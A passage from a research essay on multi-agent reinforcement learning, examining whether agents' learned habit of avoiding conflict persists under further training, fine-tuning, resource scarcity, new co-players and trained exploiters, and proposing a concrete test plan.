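A second way to dominate may still help, because the player can use whichever is quicker. If it shortens the search from 200 steps to 150, the return rises from 700 to 750, or by about 7%. Dominating would then be worthwhile only if the co-player tried to dominate in fewer than 1 in 15 episodes. So the temptation to dominate in this game was probably much weaker than it appears from the payoff table.

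Stooke and colleagues found that agents in self-play cooperated more as training went on, but tended to dominate a co-player more when it came from very early in training. They suggest that cooperation requires two capable players, so it is harder with a less capable one and becomes the preferred solution between equals.

The game's encoding supports this explanation. An agent can earn reward by cooperating only while its co-player sees the yellow pyramid. If the co-player wanders off or looks elsewhere, cooperation no longer earns reward, and one of the conditions for dominating is met. The agent might then score by dominating without having tried to shut the other player out. Stooke and colleagues don't explain how they classified behaviour, but if they went by which option was satisfied, such episodes would count as domination.

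But even the earliest checkpoint, with 10 billion steps of training, already had some skill. Another explanation, based on the payoff model, is that dominating a weak rival is safer because the rival is less likely to win. Both explanations predict more domination of early checkpoints. Testing a late agent with a co-player scripted to keep the yellow pyramid in view and never try to dominate would help distinguish them. If the agent cooperates, the early checkpoints' lack of skill was probably what prevented cooperation. If it dominates, it is taking advantage of a co-player that doesn't fight back.

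The rise in self-play has the same weakness here as in the two-sphere test, because both players change together. We would also expect it from agents that only maximise reward, since cooperating requires them to give up so little. Neither trend suggests that the agents became generally more considerate. Stooke and colleagues also observed that the agent would use its gadget to remove a player holding an object relevant to the agent's goal, whatever that player intended to do with the object.

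### When giving way has a price

In the two-sphere game, avoiding conflict takes no longer than contesting the sphere. It does take extra time in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, where one agent learned to go straight to its target and the other to give way. Reddi and Vinnicombe gave both agents a small penalty at every step as they crossed a 64-by-64 grid. The agent that gave way stepped aside first when the two started face to face, and waited when their paths crossed at right angles.

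Two agents in symmetrical positions may not share the detours needed to avoid each other, because each does better to go straight if the other is going to give way anyway. For example, if the rewards were 10 for going straight past an agent that gives way, 8 for giving way and −20 for a collision, the agent that gives way would earn 2 points less than its co-player. It would have no reason to change, because going straight would cause a collision and lower its reward by 28 points.

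The agents' roles suit their training partners but can lead to very different results with strangers. Suppose half of all agents trained in such pairs go straight and half give way, and that giving way works with any co-player. An agent that goes straight then earns 10 with half of the strangers and −20 with the other half, for an average of −5. An agent that gives way earns 8 every time. The agent with the worse role in its original pair therefore does much better among strangers, though it could lose this advantage if a co-player learned to exploit its readiness to give way.

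Unlike the players in the two-sphere test, these agents were penalized for collisions and met only their training partners. The number of training runs is also not reported, so it is unclear how reliably the roles emerge.

Avoiding conflict can go along with lower returns even when players share a reward. In Overcooked, people had fewer collisions but also delivered fewer dishes with the agents trained on varied kitchens than with E3T agents.

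### When each player waits for the other

An agent that always lets the other player decide can get stuck with a co-player that does the same. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) observed this in Task-Relay, a cooperative game in which two agents build an object with a series of tools. The agents must agree on one of five ways to build it. Only the agent holding the object can apply a tool, and changing tools takes time, so the best pairs divide the work.

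Some test partners were fixed and always built the object in one way. Others were adaptive and could follow the agent's lead, but only for some of the five ways. The table gives average returns, normalised to the game's known range, when all five ways paid equally:

| Training method | With fixed partners | With adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| SyKLRBR (five levels) | 87.56 | 8.56 |
| FCP | 90.00 | 82.72 |
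| ConventionPlay | 83.12 | 83.22 |

SyKLRBR trains agents in levels, with each level learning to respond as well as possible to the levels below it. These agents did well with partners that had already committed to a course of action. With adaptive partners, each player kept taking non-committal actions while waiting for the other to commit, and the pair built almost nothing.

ConventionPlay trains an agent with both fixed and adaptive partners, so the agent learns to propose a way of working and see whether its partner follows. This helped most when the five ways of working had different values. In that case, ConventionPlay agents averaged 53.66 with adaptive partners and FCP agents averaged 14.45, although the FCP scores varied widely between training runs. However, ConventionPlay agents waste some effort on partners that won't change. In a simple matching game with a fixed partner, they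 kept trying for a better option for three to six steps, whereas most other agents accepted the partner's choice within one to three. Sriraman and colleagues put the resulting loss with fixed partners at up to 5% when options differ in value.

Task-Relay's players share one reward and must choose the same thing, whereas in the two-sphere game both players can succeed by choosing differently. The two-sphere game also can't produce this kind of deadlock, because the co-player can use only one sphere and has no reason to wait. If both players could use either sphere, each might hold back to see which one the other wanted. One of the hand-written XLand tasks has this structure, since each player must hold one of three cubes that the other isn't holding. Stooke and colleagues report only that the agent earned some reward in it.

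Waiting can still lower returns for the flexible player, which learns its co-player's goal only by watching. In the earlier example, an agent that contests the yellow sphere with a late co-player loses 50 points on average. An agent that picks a sphere blindly contests the yellow one half the time, so it loses 25 points on average. Each step of waiting loses 1 point, so watching for more than 25 steps, or about three seconds, would lose more points than it could save.

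### When others take what the agent leaves

In games with a shared resource, restraint may benefit other players more than the agent that practises it. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenSocialJax* with agents built on large language models. Each agent reads a description of the game at every step and picks an action. It adapts by keeping notes between trials rather than by further training.

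In the game OpenCleanup, five agents earn points only for the apples they eat themselves, but apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough. Cleaning takes time that an agent could spend eating. When five different models each controlled one agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning, even after it had noted that another agent never cleaned. The mixed team collected more apples than any team of five identical models except the all-Claude team. But Claude earned far less than it had in the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

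OpenCleanup is like Chicken in that each agent would rather leave the unrewarding work of cleaning the river to someone else, but all do badly if nobody does it. Guo and colleagues checked this by instructing agents to care either about the group or only about their own score. A lone cooperator among four selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent in a group with no cooperators. Claude may therefore have done better by cleaning the river than by letting it stay dirty, even though others benefited more.

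The outcome was different in OpenHarvest, where an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. Leaving some apples on the trees helps everyone later, but nothing stops another agent from eating them first. Selfish agents earned more than cooperators no matter how many of the others cooperated. Agents in the all-Claude team averaged 13.5 points, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models' teams. In the mixed team, Claude's return fell to about the level of the others, and it stopped leaving apples to regrow, writing in one note that "Apples held back mostly go to others".

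Restraint can raise returns if the whole group practises it. The agents with the trust mechanism in *In Trust We Survive* earned strong individual returns without exhausting the resource they shared. A single restrained agent in OpenHarvest could not do this, because the other four stripped the trees. These results come from only three sampled versions of each game, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

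The flexible player in the two-sphere game doesn't depend on its co-player's restraint in this way. It can leave the yellow sphere and still earn full reward from the purple one, which its co-player has no reason to take. In OpenHarvest, an agent that leaves an apple gives up the points for it and may not get to eat what grows back.

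## Checking whether avoidance persists

Avoidance that survives more of the same training may still disappear after a short period of training on a single task, when objects become scarce, or when a co-player learns to take advantage of it. Each of these four conditions needs its own test. Stooke and colleagues measured avoidance only during the agent's original training. Most of the other evidence comes from games where researchers measured related behaviours, such as yielding, cooperating or holding fire.

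### Through further training

Researchers can test for persistence in this sense by training the agent further on the same range of games and measuring its avoidance at later checkpoints, with the same worlds and co-players each time. In XLand, avoidance rose over 13 checkpoints, the last at 130 billion steps, and Stooke and colleagues report no later measurement. DeepMind says each final-generation agent trained for 200 billion steps. If all of those steps belong to the fifth generation, the social tests did not cover the last third of that generation's training.

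The same checkpoints also played hide and seek, and those results are mildly reassuring. Later checkpoints kept improving in both roles and showed no sign of the forgetting that can occur when agents train together. But the two roles improved in turns, switching several times. At first the hiders got better while the earliest seeker remained the best choice, then the seekers caught up while the hiders stalled. Avoidance could stall in the same way. It may also be less likely to last than hiding, because it did not raise average returns in the two-sphere game. If that was also true in the training games, reward would do little to restore it once it began to fade.

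Learned yielding can be unstable even in a very simple game. In the group version of Chicken in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, agents usually settled into a fixed pecking order. But in preliminary runs with a higher learning rate, an agent would hold one rank for some time and then move to another. Measuring only while the ranks were stable would have made the order look permanent.

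### After fine-tuning on one task

Fine-tuning continues an agent's training on a narrow set of tasks. Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned the XLand agent on some of their hand-written tasks for 100 million steps, about a two-thousandth of its earlier training. Scores rose by 340% on average, and the average score went from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. An agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps reached about 9%.

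Going from 39% to 77% is slightly less than a doubling, so the 340% is presumably the average of each task's percentage gain. Tasks with low starting scores can dominate such an average. If one task goes from 10 points to 100 and another from 600 to 700, the average gain is 458%, although the total return rises by only 31%.

In one of these tasks, the agent has to lead a co-player, which follows it around, onto a particular floor. The agent never managed this before fine-tuning and did it consistently afterwards, so half an hour of training was enough to change how it dealt with another player. Stooke and colleagues report no social tests of the fine-tuned agents, so nobody knows whether they still left the yellow sphere alone.

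Whether avoidance persists probably depends on the task. In King of the Hill, another of the hand-written tasks, a player earns reward only while it is alone at the top. There is no uncontested hilltop, so training on this task rewards pushing the other player away. In Find Cube, the agent only has to find a cube. The task rewards neither contesting nor avoidance, so avoidance could fade because the agent never uses it. Something similar happened in Overcooked, where extra training in one kitchen made agents worse in others.

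A useful test would be to fine-tune one copy of the agent on a contested task, another on a solitary task, and a third on the original mixture of games, all for the same number of steps. If all three copies lose the habit of avoiding conflict equally, the narrow task didn't cause the loss.

### When resources or layouts change

The best-known evidence that conflict depends on surroundings comes from Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017). In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, they trained pairs of agents in Gathering, a grid game in which each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed delay. Players can fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points directly, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

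Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed a rival, and trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting. They measured aggression as the rate of beam use while both players were present. Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or removals were long, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the rate of beam use, the rate almost always rose.

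These results show what agents learn under scarcity, which may differ from what a peaceful agent does when scarcity begins. Each setting had its own agents, trained there from the start. Leibo and colleagues did pair agents from peaceful settings with agents from aggressive ones, but they used those games to calculate payoffs and do not report whether the peaceful agents began to fire. The payoffs suggest that they would have had reason to, because in most of the settings that posed a social dilemma, firing earned more reward than not firing, whatever the other player did. When both players fire, they take turns removing each other and each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a player that never fires gets no time alone with them.

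Agents with larger networks also fired more, according to Leibo and colleagues because aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples. So did agents that gave more weight to later rewards, except where apples grew back faster than anyone could collect them. In Gathering, then, peace was the easy default, and more capable agents were less peaceful. XLand's agents were more peaceful at later checkpoints, perhaps because a second sphere of equal value was always available to them.

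Two agents that never fire at each other can still race for the same apple, so holding fire is also different from choosing an uncontested object. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) introduced a variant closer to the two-sphere game. In Apple-Pear, one player gets 1 point for an apple and 0.5 for a pear, and the other gets the reverse. A cooperative player collects only the fruit it prefers. For each fruit it leaves, it forgoes 0.5 points, minus the points it would lose by fetching it, and allows the other player to gain 1. An experimenter could vary the 0.5 to find the value at which an agent starts taking the other player's fruit.

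The layout can also affect how much conflict there is to avoid. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses two maps for a version of Gathering, a small one with a single dense grove in the middle and a larger one with many scattered groves. An agent that avoids others by moving to an empty grove could do this only on the larger map. Constant encounters on the small map would not show that it had lost the habit, because it would have nowhere else to go. A fair test on a new layout therefore has to include somewhere the agent can go without competition.

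Researchers still use Gathering, but not always with scarce apples. The version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) has about 120 places where apples grow, and each apple returns after 25 steps. That allows up to about 120/25 = 4.8 apples per step, while an agent that moves one square at a time can collect at most one per step. Two agents could never exhaust the supply, so peaceful behaviour between them would be weak evidence of how they would behave under scarcity.

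#### When the other player changes

Whether an agent yields can depend on who its opponent is. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* separately trained 300 populations of six agents. In every game of Chicken, an agent saw only its opponent's index number. The populations formed 248 different pecking orders, only 17 of which contained loops, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. Which agent ended up on top was arbitrary, but each population consistently kept to its own order.

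To test whether recognition caused this, the researchers replaced the index number with a random one in a growing share of games. As agents became less able to identify their opponents, the two members of a pair became more similar in how aggressively they treated each other. If an agent moved to a population where a weaker player had the index number of an opponent it used to yield to, it would presumably yield to that player too, at least at first.

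The pecking order can outlast the agents that created it. The researchers placed two experienced agents among four untrained ones and trained only the newcomers. At the median, 80% of the six relationships among the newcomers (about five) matched those in the experienced agents' old population, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The experienced agents passed on the order by playing aggressively against every agent they used to dominate, which penalized newcomers for challenging them.

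XLand agents receive no index number, but they can see a co-player's colour and movements. A test of persistence should therefore change the co-player's colour and policy separately. If avoidance disappears when only the colour changes, the agent had learned to avoid conflict only with players that looked a certain way.

### Against a co-player that takes advantage

A co-player can benefit from an agent's readiness to give way even without training to exploit it. The harder test is to freeze the agent and train a co-player to exploit its habits. One line of related research studies how agents that adapt to each other become open to pressure, and another trains opponents to beat one fixed agent.

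#### Adaptation, extortion and cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. In each round, both players get 1 point if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, although both do better if they cooperate throughout than if they both defect.

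The learning agents were networks with a memory of the whole episode. They played half their episodes against another learning agent and half against simple fixed opponents. Five random numbers defined each fixed opponent: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out from play. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both a standard learning algorithm and a new one, in which the agent predicts how the game will continue and favours actions with better predicted results.

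The paper reports two ablations, and both ended in mutual defection:

- The researchers told each agent at the start of an episode whether its opponent was a learning agent and, if not, gave it the opponent's five probabilities. The agent then had no need to infer anything.
- They removed the fixed opponents, so that agents trained only against another learning agent. For the new algorithm, they also replaced the games used for pretraining with random play, so this ablation changed two things at once.

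To explain the cooperation, the researchers rebuilt it in stages, first training an agent only against the fixed opponents. The agent learned to identify an opponent within the episode and switch to the best reply without any change to its network's weights, which is called in-context learning.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping the larger share of the points. With the standard algorithm, the extorter averaged about 1.25 points, more than the 1 point each player gets from mutual cooperation. If that is the average per round, the payoffs limit its victim to at most 0.5. A score of 0.5 would still be more than the zero the victim would get if both players defected, which is why extortion can work on a player that looks for the best reply.

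Finally, the researchers trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, first within episodes and then through changes to the weights, and both became more cooperative. With the standard algorithm, some pairs reached cooperation and then fell back to mutual defection as training continued, depending on the random seed.

These findings imply that a co-player can steer an agent that avoids conflict by watching and responding to it, which is the kind of agent the controls for the two-sphere game are meant to detect. The original game gives the co-player no reason to do this, because it has nothing more to gain once the agent leaves the yellow sphere. A test of exploitation needs a game in which yielding lowers the agent's reward and raises the co-player's.

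#### Opponents trained to beat one agent

Playing well against familiar opponents does little to protect an agent from an opponent trained to beat it. In the classic demonstration, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The adversary did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn to use the same trick.

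Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first added positions from the known attack to KataGo's training. The defended program never lost to the original adversary, but the adversary won 92% of games after further training, which took only 8% as much computing as the defence.

In the second defence, the adversary and the defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary learned to beat it in 81% of games using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. The new adversary did worse when the defender searched more moves ahead. The third defence, a different type of neural network, also failed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be the underlying problem, because an agent playing against a copy of itself never explores certain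 kinds of position.

The same pattern appears in more recent work outside Go. In the two-player game tested in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained against a growing league of opponents were harder to exploit than an agent trained alone, but a newly trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

These contests are all zero-sum, unlike most situations that call for conflict avoidance. In those situations, an adversary trained only to lower the agent's reward can succeed by sabotage, such as standing in front of the plates in a cooking game. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, prevent this by requiring the adversary to play a strategy that would be best with at least one possible partner. The adversary trains only to earn reward with a helper, and the helper learns to teach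 it habits that lower the reward of the agent under attack.

One weakness was a failure of avoidance. In a small Overcooked kitchen, a self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with the adversary. The agent's play relied on both cooks circling clockwise. The adversary circled anticlockwise, which is just as sensible, so the two met head on, and each acted as if the other would move.

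Lauffer and colleagues had more success with defence than Tseng and colleagues. In a coin-collecting game where players couldn't see each other, a self-play agent's average reward fell from 0.98 in training to 0.16 under the most damaging of these attacks. The average reward of an agent trained with such adversaries fell from 0.93 to 0.84. But the game is much smaller than Go, and the attacks came from the same family as the adversaries used in training.

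### A test plan

A new study could use a fast grid world with two players, each with its own goal and reward. The experimenters would train 20 agents from different random seeds on varied games, leaving out the two-sphere game and its close variants. They would save each agent at the end of its planned training, then keep training it and save it again at 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times the planned length.

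Each checkpoint plays in 1,000 new worlds where both spheres are equally far away. It plays each world twice, once with a co-player that needs the yellow sphere and once with one that needs the purple sphere. This comes to 160,000 episodes for all 20 agents, slightly fewer than in the original XLand test. The effect, as defined earlier, is how far the co-player's need shifts the agent's choice.

The co-players should be frozen agents from separate training runs, and every checkpoint should face the same ones. They should also differ in style, as in *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trained a poker agent against strong players, past versions of itself, and hand-written players that were too aggressive or too cautious. Here, hand-written co-players could include one that never gives up an object and one that drops it as soon as anyone approaches.

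#### What counts as persistence

The experimenters should fix a rule before they see any results. One reasonable rule is that avoidance persists if the agents keep at least half of the original effect. For each agent, they calculate

D = later effect − ½ × original effect.

If D varies between agents with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average over 20 agents has a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 points. With an original effect of 40 points, the verdicts would be:

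| Later effect | Average D | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 3 to 17 | Avoidance persists |
| 22 | 2 | −5 to 9 | Undecided |
| 10 | −10 | −17 to −3 | Avoidance is lost |

The test can show that avoidance has faded only if the original effect was clearly above zero. The experimenters should also report how often an agent moves neither sphere.

The same rule applies to the three fine-tuned copies of each agent. They play the two-sphere test after fine-tuning for a two-thousandth of the original training, as in XLand, and again after ten times as much fine-tuning. If the copies trained on narrow tasks lose the effect and the copies trained on the mixture keep it, fine-tuning caused the loss.

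#### Allowing for sensible changes

When conditions change, contesting an object may become the better choice, and an agent that then contests it has not lost anything. The experimenters therefore need to know what each choice earns. In the earlier example with a strong rival, avoiding conflict earned 700 points and contesting earned 680. Suppose the uncontested sphere moves d steps further away. An agent that avoids conflict loses d points, whereas an agent that contests needs that sphere only in the 60% of cases where it loses, so it loses 0.6d. The two choices are equal when

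700 − d = 680 − 0.6d,

which gives d = 50. An agent that contests the nearer sphere at 25 extra steps is giving up points and has lost its avoidance in this sense. An agent that contests it at 100 extra steps is choosing well. The experimenters should run this test first without any retraining, to see how the existing policy copes, and then after retraining under the new conditions.

#### Adding an exploiter

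In the last test, the experimenters freeze each agent and train a new co-player against it in a game where yielding earns fewer points. An episode could have ten rounds, each with a near sphere worth 10 points and a far one worth 4. If both players go for the same sphere, neither earns anything. Two players who take turns at the near sphere earn 70 each. If an agent always yields, it earns 40 and the co-player exploiting it earns 100.

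The exploiter should train to maximise its own reward, so that it isn't rewarded simply for harming the agent. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) trains its exploiters this way over six rounds and improves the agent's learning rule between rounds. A quarter of the agent's own training compute is a fair budget for the exploiter, since the successful Go adversaries described above used between roughly 5% and 26% of their victims' training compute. Failing to find an exploit with much less would be weak evidence that none exists.

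Avoidance should be judged by the agent's choices rather than its return, because an agent that yields in every round has kept its avoidance even though its return falls from 70 points to 40. An agent that yields in one round and insists on the near sphere in the next is much harder to exploit. When it insists, the exploiter gets 4 points for going to the far sphere and nothing for fighting, so the exploiter does best by taking turns, and both earn 70.

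If the experimenters retrain an agent that did badly, they should test it against a newly trained exploiter. KataGo's defended versions beat the adversaries they had trained against, but newly trained adversaries could still beat them.
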